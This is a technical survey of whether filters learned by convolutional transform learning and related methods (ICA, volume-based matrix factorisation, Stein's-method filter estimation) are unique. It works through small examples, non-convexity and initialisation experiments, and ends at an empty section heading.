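The exponent p affects how much the penalty on inner products differs between duplicate filters and well-spread ones. Suppose we start with the filters (1, 0) and (0, 1) and add either a second copy of both or the pair (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). With copies, each filter has one inner product of 1 and the rest are 0, so the squares sum to 1. With the other pair, each filter has two inner products of size 0.71, and their squares also sum to 1. A squared penalty is therefore the same for exact duplicates and well-spread filters. With p = 20,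 the sum for each filter is still 1 with the copies but only about 0.002 with the well-spread filters.

Ravishankar used p = 20 to learn 128 filters of 64 values each from an image. The largest inner product between any two was 0.88, which corresponds to an angle of about 28 degrees, so the filters were distinct but some were quite similar.

Eksioglu and Bayir, in *K-SVD meets Transform Learning*, agree that the log-determinant term enforces only full rank in this setting. They drop it and handle duplicates more bluntly, replacing a newly learned filter with a random one whenever its absolute inner product with an earlier filter exceeds 0.95. In two examples, the largest absolute inner products between the final filters were 0.946 and 0.942, just under the limit. The replacement step keeps the filters apart, but it also adds randomness to training, so it gives no reason to expect the same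 filters from another run.

### Constraining the condition number directly

The penalties control the condition number only indirectly, since the user chooses λ and μ and sees the resulting condition number only afterwards. Pătrașcu, Rusu and Irofti (2024) call this control "blind" in *Learning Explicitly Conditioned Sparsifying Transforms*. They replace both penalties with two constraints, that the condition number be at most ρ and that ‖T‖ equal τ, where the user chooses ρ and τ.

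This guarantees a limit on the condition number but leaves at least as much freedom as before. Both requirements concern only the singular values in T = UΣVᵀ, so U and V can be any orthogonal matrices. With ρ = 1, the permitted matrices are exactly the scaled orthogonal ones that minimise the penalties, and a larger ρ permits more. With ρ = 2 and τ = √2, the pair (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) meets both requirements, as do the two orthogonal pairs in the table. For 25 filters of 25 values, fixing ‖T‖ removes one of the 625 dimensions, and an upper limit above 1 on the condition number removes none. Pătrașcu and colleagues want this extra freedom because it lets the filters fit the data more closely than orthogonal filters can.

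Pistol (2026), in *Learning Doubly Sparse Explicitly Conditioned Transforms*, keeps these constraints and builds the transform as a product TΦ, where Φ is a fixed orthogonal transform, such as the DCT, and T is a learned matrix with few nonzero entries. The paper's uniqueness result concerns only one step of the algorithm. After each update, the algorithm moves T to the nearest matrix that meets the constraints, and Pistol argues that there is only one such matrix. Even if that is so, different matrices can have different nearest neighbours, so two runs can still end with different filters.

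The result also needs an exception for matrices without full rank. Let T have columns (1, 0) and (0, 0), with ρ = 1 and τ = √2. The matrix with columns (1, 0) and (0, 1) is as close to T as any permitted matrix can be, and so is the matrix with columns (1, 0) and (0, −1). The nearest permitted matrix is therefore not unique, although its singular values are.

Pistol's sparsity penalty on T constrains the orientation more, because it sums the absolute values of the entries and so depends on more than the singular values. The sum is 2 for the identity matrix of size two, but 2.83 for a rotation by 45 degrees. If ρ = 1 and each singular value is 1, the sum is lowest when every row and column of T has a single nonzero entry, 1 or −1. Without any data, the filters would therefore be those of Φ, up to order and sign. For two values, choosing the DCT as Φ gives the average-and-difference pair, and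 choosing the identity gives the single-sample pair. The filters are then essentially unique, but the user has chosen them in advance. Pistol sets ρ above 1 and fits T to data, which lets the learned filters differ from those of Φ.

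## Does the full training problem have only one solution?

The full training problem has more than one solution. The data and the sparse codes rule out most of the rotations that the penalties alone allow, but reordering the filters always gives another solution, and different starting points can lead training to different local minima. In the most direct test so far, Ravishankar and Bresler learned 64 filters from the same photograph four times. The runs reached nearly the same objective value, but their filters did not all match.

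### The cost without the codes

CTL learns the filters and the codes together, but the best code for a filter output u is ReLU(u − β), where β is the weight of the sparsity penalty, so we can eliminate the codes and look at the filters alone. Substituting this code into the fit and sparsity terms leaves a cost that depends only on u:

- h(u) = ½u² if u is at most β
- h(u) = βu − ½β² if u is greater than β

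The two formulas agree at u = β, where both give ½β². The remaining problem is to choose the filter matrix T that minimises the sum of h(u) over all outputs, plus the norm and log-determinant penalties.

The penalties are the same for every rotation of a set of perpendicular filters, but h usually is not. Take the signal 0, 1, 0 again, whose windows are (0, 1) and (1, 0), so that the outputs of a filter of length two are just its own two numbers. With β = 0.5, some pairs of perpendicular filters of length 1 have these costs:

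| Filters | Sum of h |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.750 |
| (0, 1) and (1, 0) | 0.750 |
| (0.87, 0.50) and (−0.50, 0.87) | 0.866 |
| (1, 0) and (0, −1) | 0.875 |
| (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) | 0.936 |

All five pairs have the same penalties, but the filters that copy single samples fit the data better because the signal is a single spike. The signs now affect the objective too, since a negative output increases it more than a positive one of the same size.

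The data never determine the order of the filters, because a sum is the same in any order. As long as a layer has no more filters than values per filter, the log-determinant penalty rules out identical filters, so swapping two of them always gives a different T with the same objective value. With two or more filters, CTL therefore cannot have a strictly unique minimiser, and its filters are at best essentially unique.

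If β is set too high, the training problem has a continuous family of equally good solutions. When no output exceeds β, the sum of h is ½‖ST‖², where S holds the windows of the data and T holds the filters. Replacing the filters with rotated mixtures of one another changes neither this sum nor the penalties.

### Why the problem is not convex

The training problem is not convex, although Maggu and colleagues relied on its convexity when they stated that the starting value of T plays no role. If a cost is convex, its value midway between two points is never more than the average of its values at those points. This fails for two values of T: the 2 × 2 identity matrix I, whose filters are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and −I, whose filters are (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Both have a finite cost because all their singular values are 1. The zero matrix lies midway between them, and its log-determinant penalty is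 infinite, so the cost there is more than the average of the other two.

Swapping two filters also shows that CTL's cost is not convex. The original T and the swapped version have the same finite cost, but at their midpoint the two filters are identical, so the penalty on duplicates makes the cost infinite. The same argument applies to any cost that ignores the order of the filters and forbids duplicates.

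Only the log-determinant penalty makes the problem non-convex. The slope of h(u) is u up to β and β beyond that, so it never decreases and h is convex. The norm penalty is convex too. Ravishankar pointed this out in the 2014 thesis with a plot of the log-determinant penalty for 2 × 2 diagonal matrices. The penalty is convex where both diagonal entries are positive and where both are negative, but not over the two regions together.

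A non-convex problem can still be harmless if every local minimum is as good as the best one. That isn't the case here. With the same signal and β = 0.5, λ = 2 and μ = 1, the full cost, including the penalties, has these local minima among others:

| Filters | Total cost |
|---|---|
| (0.88, 0) and (0, 0.88) | 2.690 |
| (0, 0.88) and (0.88, 0) | 2.690 |
| (0.88, 0) and (0, −0.82) | 2.751 |
| (−0.82, 0) and (0, −0.82) | 2.811 |

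The first two pairs are the best possible. For a filter of a given length, the sum of h is lowest when a single positive number accounts for the whole length. For filters of given lengths, the log-determinant penalty is lowest when they are perpendicular. The best filters are therefore essentially unique in this small example, but training may not find them. If CTL's algorithm starts at the third pair, with the codes that suit it, neither of its steps changes the filters or the codes. If it starts close to that pair, it returns to it.

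None of the last pair's outputs exceeds β, so all its codes are zero. Turning the pair by up to about 38 degrees leaves the cost at 2.811. Runs that stop in this region can therefore end with any filters in a continuous range, and none of these filters produces a nonzero code.

The research group's later papers claim less. *Deep Convolutional Transform Learning*, by Maggu and colleagues, calls the multi-layer problem non-convex but "multi-convex", which normally means convex in each block of variables while the others stay fixed. Even this is too strong, because the example with I and −I also works when the codes are fixed. *DeConFuse*, by Gupta and colleagues, claims only a local minimiser for the single-layer problem, shortly after saying that the penalties make the filters unique. *ConFuse*, also by Gupta and colleagues, again claims only a local minimiser. It also warns about sensitivity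 to the starting values, which would be hard to explain if the starting values of CTL played no role.

### A version with one solution

The log-determinant penalty is convex if T is restricted to symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues are all positive (positive definite matrices). This standard result may be the source of the 2018 statement. The penalty is also strictly convex on this set, meaning that its value midway between two different matrices is always below the average of its values at those matrices. Adding the convex output term and the norm penalty keeps the total strictly convex, so exactly one T minimises it. In the example, that T has the filters (0.88, 0) and (0, 0.88), and any method that reaches the minimum finds them from any permitted starting point.

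Ravishankar noted that combining this restriction with a penalty on the absolute values of the codes would make the problem jointly convex in the transform and the codes, but rejected the restriction as too severe.

The symmetry restriction is also arbitrary for filters. It requires the second number of the first filter to equal the first number of the second filter, and so on for every pair. There is no reason to expect this of filters for edges, prices or faces. With 25 filters of 25 values, this gives 300 equations, exactly as many as the dimensions that the penalties leave free, so the user would be choosing the rotation in advance instead of learning it.

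The restriction can also exclude the filters that suit the data. When each filter has two values, no positive definite T contains both an average filter and a difference filter, whatever their order, signs or scales. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) form a symmetric matrix, but one of its eigenvalues is negative. Changing the second filter to (−1, 1) makes the matrix asymmetric. The restriction could not have applied to the face experiments, since five filters of 25 values form a 25 × 5 matrix, which can't be symmetric.

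### Unique filters for fixed codes

Ravishankar and Bresler proved a uniqueness theorem for the training step that updates T while the codes stay fixed. If T is square and otherwise unrestricted, the best T is unique exactly when the matrix A^(−1/2)SᵀX is non-singular, meaning that none of its singular values is zero. In this report's notation, X holds the codes and A = SᵀS + 2μI. Since A is always invertible, the condition is equivalent to SᵀX being non-singular. Each entry of SᵀX is the sum, over all windows, of the value at one position in the window times the code of one filter.

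The proof decomposes the matrix into UΣVᵀ and finds the best T much as the filter step of CTL does, by enlarging the singular values and multiplying the result by A^(−1/2). Uniqueness can fail when a singular value is zero, because this step makes it positive. Reversing the corresponding singular vector in U then changes T but not the original matrix, which gives two different sets of filters with the same objective value. Equal nonzero singular values don't cause this problem, because their combined contribution to T is fixed even though their individual singular vectors are not.

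For example, in the third pair in the last table, the second filter's outputs are 0 and −0.82, so all its codes are zero, and so is the corresponding column of SᵀX. If we keep these codes and look for the best filters, the second one can be either (0, 0.82) or (0, −0.82), because the codes don't determine its sign. The same thing happens to any filter whose outputs never exceed β, much as a filter in an ordinary CNN stops learning when a ReLU sets all its outputs to zero.

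In CTL's algorithm, a small penalty for moving away from the previous filters determines the sign. In the example, it keeps the sign negative, which leaves the algorithm at the poor local minimum. The penalty makes the choice of sign well defined, but that choice still depends on the starting point.

Even when SᵀX is non-singular in every step, the theorem doesn't make the final filters unique. It guarantees one best set of filters for given codes, but those codes depend on the filters from earlier steps. Two runs that start with different filters get different codes and can end with different filters, even though each step is fully determined.

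### What the convergence theorem promises

Ravishankar and Bresler also proved that their algorithm is "globally convergent", meaning that it converges from every starting point, not that it finds the global minimum. The objective never increases from one iteration to the next and approaches a finite value, which may depend on the starting point.

The filters themselves converge only to what the paper calls an equivalence class of local minimisers. Membership of the class depends on cost alone, so two sets of filters can belong to it without being reordered or sign-flipped versions of each other. The theorem even allows a single run to alternate between two equally good sets, approaching one in the even rounds and the other in the odd rounds. (CTL's charge for moving away from the previous filters is meant to help here, and Maggu and colleagues state that the sequence of filters itself converges.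 But two runs can each settle down in different places.)

Some of the freedom comes from the way Ravishankar and Bresler measure sparsity. They allow at most s nonzero codes per window, of any size and sign. Suppose s is 2, and the first two filters are always both used or both unused, as with the codes (3, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 5). Then rotating the first two filters by any angle gives an equally good solution. For example, one rotation turns (3, 4, 0) into (5, 0, 0) and another turns it into (4, 3, 0), both of which stay within the limit of two.

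CTL penalises the sum of the codes instead, so its penalty would be 7β for the codes 3 and 4 but only 5β for 5 and 0. CTL may therefore leave less freedom than Ravishankar and Bresler's method, although it still has several local minima in the spike example.

In the same paper, Ravishankar and Bresler use "identifiable" in a weaker sense than usual. If the data have exactly sparse codes under some transform with condition number 1 and the right scale, that transform attains the lowest possible cost, so they call it identifiable. They also note that rotations which preserve the sparsity of the codes give equally good solutions. Their result shows that the true transform is one of the best solutions, but not that it is the only one.

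### Four starting points

Ravishankar and Bresler tested the effect of the starting point on *Barbara*, a standard test photograph of 512 × 512 pixels. They cut it into 4,096 patches of 8 × 8 pixels, subtracted each patch's mean, and learned 64 filters of 64 values with at most 11 nonzero codes per patch. They started the algorithm from four different transforms:

- the DCT
- the principal components of the patches, which are the perpendicular directions in which the patches vary most
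- the identity matrix, whose filters each copy one pixel
- a matrix of random numbers

The DCT and the principal components led to faster convergence, but all four runs ended with nearly the same objective value, sparsification error and condition number. The quality of the photographs rebuilt from their sparse codes differed by only hundredths of a decibel. The filters, however, looked "somewhat different", and Ravishankar and Bresler report that reordering them and changing their signs could not turn one set into another.

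The agreement in objective value and quality is weak evidence that the runs learned the same filters. The matching ‖T‖ of 5.14 in all four runs is also weak evidence, because the penalties largely determine it. The penalties alone would make every singular value √0.5 and ‖T‖ about 5.66, and the data reduce ‖T‖ only slightly.

It is less clear how much the filters differed, because the paper gives no correlations between matched filters and no count of those without a match. Even if 63 of the 64 filters had matched perfectly, reordering and sign changes would still not relate the sets. The experiment also used only one photograph and one setting of the penalties. It refutes the idea that every starting point leads to the same filters up to order and sign, but it doesn't show whether the differences would change an analyst's description of most of them.

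Subtracting the mean from each patch creates one small source of difference. The 64 values in every patch then add up to zero, as do the values in every column of SᵀX. This makes SᵀX singular, so the uniqueness theorem's condition fails in every round. The algorithm adds a constant to each filter, and the sign of that constant is undetermined because reversing it has no effect on patches with a mean of zero. However, the constant accounts for only about 2% of the sum of squared filter values, so it probably isn't what made the filters look different.

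Ravishankar and Bresler concluded that their algorithm is "reasonably robust, or insensitive to initialization". This is a fair summary for compressing or cleaning up images, which was their purpose, but later work has repeated the claim without that context. *Kernel Transform Learning* (2019), for example, says only that transform learning was found to be robust to initial conditions. A reader who wants to interpret the filters could easily think this means that every initialisation leads to the same filters.

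### Tests on convolutional versions

The *Barbara* experiment used separate patches rather than a sliding filter, but the two are closely related. *Learning Filter Bank Sparsifying Transforms* (2018) proves that applying a transform to an image's patches gives the same numbers as sliding the transform's filters over the image, with a step equal to the distance between patches. Ravishankar and Bresler's patches did not overlap, so their method is equivalent to moving 64 filters eight pixels at a time, whereas CTL moves its filters one pixel at a time. The other main differences are that CTL requires nonnegative codes and penalises their sum.

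The filter-bank paper includes a small restart test in which 64 filters of 8 × 8 pixels were learned from five photographs, once from a random start and once from the DCT. The filters were moved one pixel at a time. The two sets "appear similar" and did equally well at producing sparse codes and removing noise. This is a better result than in the *Barbara* experiment, but the test used only two starts and compared the filters by eye, without measuring how closely they match.

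The method also has penalties that CTL lacks, so the result may not carry over. One of them grows without limit as any two filters become alike. An early version of this penalty often produced large filters that were shifted copies of one another. For example, the filters (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, so they count as perfectly diverse under CTL's penalties, but sliding them along a signal produces the same output one position apart. The best pair in the spike example has this flaw. To prevent it, the method compares how strongly the filters respond to each frequency, which doesn't change when a filter is shifted.

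Such penalties could make two runs agree by favouring certain shapes regardless of the data. The researchers raise this worry and say that their penalties naturally promote Gabor-like filters, which are short stretches of a wave. Filters learned from 200 other photographs were also much like those from the original five. To check that the data mattered, the researchers trained on a highly symmetric geometric image. They again found edge detectors, but also filters with structure specific to that image. The data therefore do influence the filters, but the penalties may contribute as much as the data to the similarity of the two runs.

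*Convolutional Analysis Operator Learning* requires its filters to be perpendicular or adds a diversity penalty, and it uses both random and fixed starting filters. It reports that its learned filters correspond to those of an earlier patch-based method. But that comparison used the fixed starting filters, which came from the earlier method, so it doesn't show whether other starting filters would give the same result.

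The most encouraging evidence comes from *Analysis of Fast Structured Dictionary Learning* (2018), which studies transforms whose filters are exactly perpendicular and of equal length, and assumes that one such transform generated the data. It proves that under certain conditions, training converges to that transform from any start close enough to it. In its experiments, the algorithm recovered it even from starts quite far away.

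## Under what conditions are learned filters provably unique?

Learned filters are provably unique, up to order and sometimes scale or sign, only when the penalty is combined with an assumption about the data. Some theorems assume that the data are mixtures of statistically independent sources, and others assume that the codes spread widely enough over their permitted range. Both kinds of theorem use a determinant, but the determinant is not enough by itself to guarantee uniqueness. Labels can replace these assumptions, although with several filters the method described below recovers only the space they span. Uniqueness is also a poor indicator of usefulness. With non-negative data and no sparsity weight, CTL can have an essentially unique solution whose filters only copy the input.

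### Independent sources

Suppose two loudspeakers play different pieces of music and two microphones each record a mixture. Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes the pieces are statistically independent and recovers them from the recordings without knowing the mixing proportions. For filters, the recordings correspond to the values in a window, and the pieces of music correspond to the outputs of the right filters.

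ICA's usual objective contains the same log-determinant term as CTL. Let T be a square filter matrix with columns t₁ to tₙ, and let p be the assumed probability density of each source. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, derives the density of a window s, which in this notation is

|det T| × p(t₁·s) × … × p(tₙ·s),

where t₁·s is the output of the first filter. The product of densities expresses independence, and the determinant corrects for stretching. For example, the filters (2, 0) and (0, 1) double areas, so if their outputs fill a square of area 1 evenly, the windows fill an area of only ½ and must be twice as dense. Taking logarithms and adding up over N windows gives the log-likelihood

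N log|det T| + Σ log p(u),

where the sum runs over all outputs u. Maximising this is the same as minimising −N log|det T| − Σ log p(u). The first term is CTL's log-determinant penalty with λ = N. In ICA, nobody has to add this term to prevent degenerate filters, because it follows from the rule that probabilities add up to 1.

Once we substitute the best codes, CTL's cost is Σ h(u) plus the two penalties, where h grows quadratically for negative outputs and linearly for large positive ones. If we choose a source density proportional to exp(−N h(u)/λ), the ICA objective becomes CTL's cost without the norm penalty, up to a constant and a change of scale. Ravishankar and Bresler remark that a cost like that of their own method, but without the norm penalty, had already appeared in work on separating mixed signals, and that transforms learned without that penalty perform poorly in signal processing.

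The link does not hold if the sparsity weight β is zero, because h is then zero for every positive output. The "density" would be constant over all positive outputs, so it could not integrate to 1.

### At most one Gaussian source

The uniqueness theorem behind ICA goes back to Pierre Comon's 1994 work. Suppose a window is an invertible linear mixture of as many independent sources as it has values, no source is constant, and at most one has a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. Then the set of filters that gives independent, non-constant outputs is unique up to order, scale and sign. If every source has variance 1, only order and sign are undetermined.

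Requiring independent outputs does not make the filters unique when two of the sources are Gaussian. Suppose the left and right values of each window are independent Gaussians with mean zero and the same variance. Their sum and difference are then also independent Gaussians. The filters (1, 0) and (0, 1) have independent outputs, but so do (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 and every other rotation of the pair. All these pairs produce outputs with exactly the same distribution, so no amount of data can distinguish a model that copies single values from one that measures their average and difference.

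If we replace the Gaussians with coin flips, so that each value is 1 or −1, the difference is zero whenever the sum is 2 or −2. The sum and difference are still uncorrelated, but they are no longer independent. The average-and-difference pair therefore fails the test, while the single-sample pair passes.

The general argument uses the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, to which *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (2024) traces Comon's result. Two weighted sums of independent variables can be independent only if every variable that appears in both is Gaussian. A non-Gaussian source can therefore contribute to only one output. If all the sources are non-Gaussian, each output must carry exactly one of them, because there are as many outputs as sources and every source must appear in some output. The argument still works if one source is Gaussian. That source must have an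 output to itself, and if it also contributed to another output, the two outputs would be correlated.

For CTL, this gives a uniqueness result under strict conditions: T is square, β is positive, there is no norm penalty, and the sources follow the density proportional to exp(−N h(u)/λ). With unlimited data and λ in fixed proportion to N, only the correct filters then minimise the cost, up to order. The density also fixes their sign and scale because it is asymmetric and has a definite width. A norm penalty moves the filters away from this solution, but the effect shrinks if λ grows with the number of windows and μ does not. Gupta and colleagues made no such assumption about the distribution of their data when they wrote that the penalties make the filters unique.

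In practice the true density is unknown. Forré works out how wrong the assumed density can be before the correct filters stop being a stable end point of a standard ICA algorithm. This result only covers runs that start near the correct filters, so it doesn't rule out other end points.

The theorem also doesn't extend to layers with more filters than values in the window. If there are more sources than values and no source is Gaussian, the data still determine how each source contributes to the window, provided no two sources contribute in proportional ways. But linear filters cannot recover all the sources from fewer values, so this doesn't make the filters of such a layer unique.

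### How well do image patches fit?

Overlapping patches of an image share many of their pixels, so they are certainly not independent of one another. This matters less than one might expect. ICA needs the sources within one window to be independent, and as Forré points out, it makes no such demand across windows. As long as averages over the windows settle down to stable values, overlap affects only how fast they do so. (Some variety is essential. If every window were identical, the likelihood could grow without limit.)

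A sliding window can also depend on more independent sources than Comon's theorem allows. Suppose each signal value is the sum of two neighbouring numbers in a sequence of independent, non-Gaussian numbers. A window of two values then depends on three of these numbers, but the theorem allows only two. No two nonzero filters of length two have independent outputs here, because both outputs always depend on at least one common number. So even when a signal is produced by convolving independent sources, its windows can violate the assumption.

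Photographs also violate the independence assumption. Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009), in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, measured how much statistical dependence ICA removes from image patches. Their baseline was random decorrelation, which makes the outputs uncorrelated but otherwise picks the filters at random. ICA removed only about 3% more dependence than this baseline, for both colour and grey images. A spherically symmetric model with two parameters, which ignores the specific shape of the filters, described the filter outputs significantly better than a model with independent outputs.

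If decorrelated patches were exactly spherical, every rotation of the filters would fit equally well, as with Gaussian sources. The 3% suggests that some rotations fit real patches better than others, but only slightly. Even a slight difference may be enough to steer an algorithm, and Eichhorn and colleagues note that ICA reliably finds localised, oriented filters in photographs. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) adds that the ICA filters Bell and Sejnowski reported in 1997 closely resemble those from sparse coding, which has a different objective. This is good evidence that a general type of filter recurs, but it doesn't show whether each individual filter does, and Comon's theorem can't settle that for data that break its main assumption.

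*Beyond independent component analysis* (2025) weakens the independence assumption in Comon's theorem to pairwise mean independence, where knowing one source doesn't change the expected value of another. Two sources can then grow and shrink together in magnitude, as long as their signs stay unpredictable. No theorem based on mean independence can cover exactly spherical data, because any perpendicular filters have mean-independent outputs on such data. *Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures* (2026) allows any dependence between the sources, but needs mixtures from several domains.

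### Scattered codes

Nonnegative matrix factorisation can use geometry instead of independence. In hyperspectral imaging, for example, each pixel records light at many wavelengths, and its spectrum is roughly a weighted sum of the spectra of the materials in view. The data matrix is X = WHᵀ, where each column of W is the spectrum of one material and each row of H holds the nonnegative amounts of the materials in one pixel.

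With three materials, such as water, soil and trees, we can rescale the amounts in each pixel to add up to 1 and plot the pixel as a dot in a triangle. A pixel at a corner contains only one material, and a pixel on a side lacks one of the three. The largest circle that fits inside the triangle touches each side at its midpoint. The amounts are sufficiently scattered if a rubber band stretched around the dots encloses this circle and touches it only at those three midpoints.

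Pixels that contain 70% of one material and 30% of another, in all six combinations, are sufficiently scattered. Pixels with a 60/40 split are not, because the band cuts across the circle near each corner. Older theorems required a pure pixel for every material, which is a much stronger condition.

For r materials, the circle becomes the cone of all vectors x whose entries add up to at least √(r − 1) times the length of x. Every vector in this cone must be a non-negative combination of the rows of H. *Maximum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Vu Thanh and Gillis, 2026) states the condition on touching in a form that will be useful for CTL: if every code vector is a non-negative combination of the columns of an orthogonal matrix Q, then Q must be a permutation matrix, which only reorders the coordinates.

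Fu and colleagues choose the exact factorisation with non-negative H that has the smallest det(WᵀW), which measures the volume that the columns of W span. They also require each column of H to sum to 1, which only fixes the scale. If W has full column rank and the true H is sufficiently scattered, every optimal solution equals the true factors up to order and scale.

In the proof, any competing set of codes has the form HA for some invertible matrix A, and W must change inversely to compensate, which divides det(WᵀW) by det(A)². Because the codes are scattered and must stay non-negative, no column of A can be longer than 1. The determinant of a matrix is at most the product of its columns' lengths, so |det A| is at most 1, and the competing W spans at least as much volume as the true one. The volumes are equal only if the columns of A have length 1 and are at right angles, which makes A orthogonal.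 The determinant therefore narrows the choice from all invertible matrices to rotations and reflections, and the condition on touching is needed to reduce these to permutations.

*Polytopic Matrix Factorization* (Tatli and Erdogan, 2022) proves the same kind of theorem for codes confined to other flat-sided shapes, using a method that maximises the determinant of the codes' correlation matrix. The theorem compares the spread of the codes with the largest ellipsoid inside the shape. If each code has two entries between −1 and 1, the shape is a square and the ellipsoid is a circle of radius 1. The eight points (±1, ±0.5) and (±0.5, ±1) are sufficiently scattered, so the solution is unique up to order and sign. If 0.5 is replaced with √2 − 1 (about 0.414), the points form a regular octagon whose sides all touch the circle. Rotating the octagon by 45 degrees gives an equally good solution, so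 the solution is no longer unique. The theorem covers infinitely many shapes, but they must meet a symmetry condition.

The codes may be correlated, because only their outline matters. Repeating one of the eight points a thousand times would create a strong correlation without changing the outline. *Biologically-Plausible Determinant Maximization Neural Networks for Blind Separation of Correlated Sources* (Bozkurt, Pehlevan and Erdogan, 2022) uses this to separate sources that violate ICA's independence assumption. *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* (Vu Thanh, 2024) gives uniqueness results for several other models, all of which assume sufficiently scattered factors.

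These guarantees apply to data that fit the model exactly. Vu Thanh and Gillis show that, for such data, minimising the volume of W is equivalent to maximising the volume of the codes. With noise, the two approaches can give different results. As the weight on the volume term grows, minimising the volume of W shrinks the spectra towards zero, and on one set of images a weight of 50 eliminated one material's spectrum. Maximising the volume of the codes instead pushes each pixel towards a single material, with equally many pixels for each. The result for noisy data can therefore depend as much on the penalty as on the materials.

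CTL's log-determinant penalty is closely related to the second approach. If the codes equal the filter outputs exactly, so that X = ST, then det(XᵀX) = det(T)² det(SᵀS). The windows in S are fixed, so raising |det T| enlarges the volume of the codes. CTL limits that volume by penalising the size of the filters, whereas Tatli and Erdogan constrain the codes.

### Unique filters that copy the input

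The scattering condition yields a uniqueness theorem for CTL itself, though the result is unfavourable to the method. If the data and codes are non-negative, T is square and β = 0, then with the best codes a negative output u adds ½u² to the objective and a positive one adds nothing.

This part of the objective is never negative. The two penalties are lowest when T = cQ, where Q is orthogonal and c = √(λ/(2μ)). The total therefore reaches its lower bound exactly when T has this form and no filter has a negative output on any window. Ravishankar and Bresler's result about error-free transforms with condition number 1 and the right scale uses the same kind of bound.

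When Q is the identity matrix, each filter copies one value of the window, multiplied by c, so the filters always reach this bound on non-negative data. With 25 such filters of 5 × 5 pixels, the features would be 25 shifted copies of the image.

Whether anything else does equally well depends on the windows. The outputs SQ are all non-negative exactly when every window is a non-negative combination of the columns of Q. The condition that Vu Thanh and Gillis state for codes, applied to windows, leaves only permutation matrices. If the windows are sufficiently scattered, the copying filters are thus the only minimisers, and nothing but their order is free. (The rest of the scattering condition isn't needed. In the theorem of Fu and colleagues it helps to make A orthogonal, and here the two penalties do that for Q.)

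With λ = 2 and μ = 1, so that c = 1, three small datasets give these results:

| Windows | Pairs of filters with the lowest cost, up to order |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Only (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
| (2, 1) and (1, 2) | (1, 0) and (0, 1), turned by up to 26.6 degrees either way |
| (1, 2) and (2, 5) | (1, 0) and (0, 1), turned by up to 63.4 degrees anticlockwise or 21.8 clockwise |

The range in the last row includes (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2, which measure a window's average and rise, because both windows rise. For windows of three values, the same calculation as for the materials shows that the six orderings of (7, 3, 0) are sufficiently scattered, so only the copying filters minimise the objective.

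Uniqueness here depends on the zeros in these windows. If every value in a finite dataset is positive, all the outputs of the copying filters are positive too, and they stay positive if we rotate the filters slightly. Adding 1 to every pixel of an image therefore turns an essentially unique solution into a continuous family, even though it changes only the image's brightness. Subtracting the mean instead makes some of the data negative, so the copying filters no longer reach the lower bound.

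Uniqueness also fails when there are fewer filters than values in each filter, however well the data are scattered. With four filters of length five, as Gupta and colleagues use in the first layer of DeConFuse, three can copy the third, fourth and fifth input values in each window. The fourth can be c(1, 0, 0, 0, 0), c(0.6, 0.8, 0, 0, 0) or any other non-negative mixture of the first two values with Euclidean norm c. All these sets minimise the single-layer objective on any non-negative data.

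Copying can also be a solution for complete models. In *ConFuse*, Gupta and colleagues require the fused features to be non-negative "to avoid trivial solutions", but put no sparsity penalty on them. If the inputs are non-negative and the activation is a ReLU, the filters and the fusion layer after them can both copy single values. This gives a perfect fit and minimises every penalty, so this trivial solution is a global minimiser. Low forecasting errors would not rule it out, because copies of recent prices predict tomorrow's price well.

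CTL's trained filters need not be copies, because the first CTL paper includes a sparsity penalty and training may not reach a global minimum. But a very small sparsity weight β would move the best filters only slightly, since the objective changes continuously with β. To produce informative filters, the sparsity term must be strong enough to outweigh the advantage of copying, yet not so strong that it sets all the codes to zero.

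### Recovering filters from labelled data

Labels provide information that the inputs alone lack. *Learning CNN Filters via Generalized Stein's Method* uses them to estimate the first-layer filters of a CNN without training the network. It models the label as

Y = f(XΘ) + noise,

where each row of X is a window of the image, each column of Θ is a filter, and f is an unknown function that stands for the ReLU and all later layers.

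The simplest case has a single window x of independent standard Gaussian values, one filter b of length 1, and a label f(b·x). If we multiply each x by its label and average over many examples, the result approaches b times the average slope of f, by Stein's identity. If f is ReLU, the slope is 1 with probability 1/2 and 0 otherwise, so the average approaches b/2. For the rise filter b = (−0.71, 0, 0.71), that is about (−0.35, 0, 0.35). We can therefore find the filter's direction without knowing f.

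For other input distributions, the method replaces x with the score, which measures how quickly the log-density of the inputs falls as each value changes. The error for a single filter provably shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of values in the filter and n is the number of images. Quadrupling the number of images therefore roughly halves the error. Gaussian inputs are the easiest case for this method, although ICA fails on them.

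The method works only if the average slope of f is nonzero. If the label is |b·x|, the size of the rise or fall, the positive and negative slopes cancel, so the average contains no information about b.

With several filters, the method recovers only their span, because the unknown f can undo any invertible mixing of their outputs. For example, the earlier pairs P and Q both span the set of filters whose middle value is zero. An analyst who knows this span can tell that the first layer ignores the middle value, but not whether the network measures level and rise (P) or copies the two outer values (Q).

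The algorithm still has to return particular filters, so it uses a singular value decomposition to choose perpendicular ones. These may well be the same in every run on the same data, but the algorithm makes that choice, and the researchers explicitly do not assume that a CNN's own filters are perpendicular. A more specific model could determine more about the filters. For example, applying a ReLU to each filter's output usually prevents such mixing, but the method allows any f, so it cannot use this.

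How much the span determines about the filters depends on how many there are. Three filters of 4 × 4 pixels contain 48 numbers. Their span determines 39 degrees of freedom and leaves nine open, three of which are the filters' scales. Any sixteen linearly independent 4 × 4 filters span the space of all 4 × 4 filters, so their span gives no information about any individual filter.

The researchers tested three-filter and one-filter models on 10,590 slices from 1,059 brain scans. They generated artificial labels from known 4 × 4 filters and divided each image into 144 non-overlapping windows, as earlier CNN theory often does. They treated the images as Gaussian, with a mean and covariance estimated from the data. Their method came closer to the span of the true filters than networks trained with Adam, a form of gradient descent, even when those networks had the same architecture as the one that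 produced the labels.

This comparison measures the distance between spans, so for three filters it doesn't show that either method found the individual filters. A second experiment used patients' real scores on a test of cognitive impairment as labels. Any true filters are unknown in that case, so the researchers could compare the methods only by how well their features predicted the scores.

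## Can ordinary CNN training be regularised so that its filters are unique?

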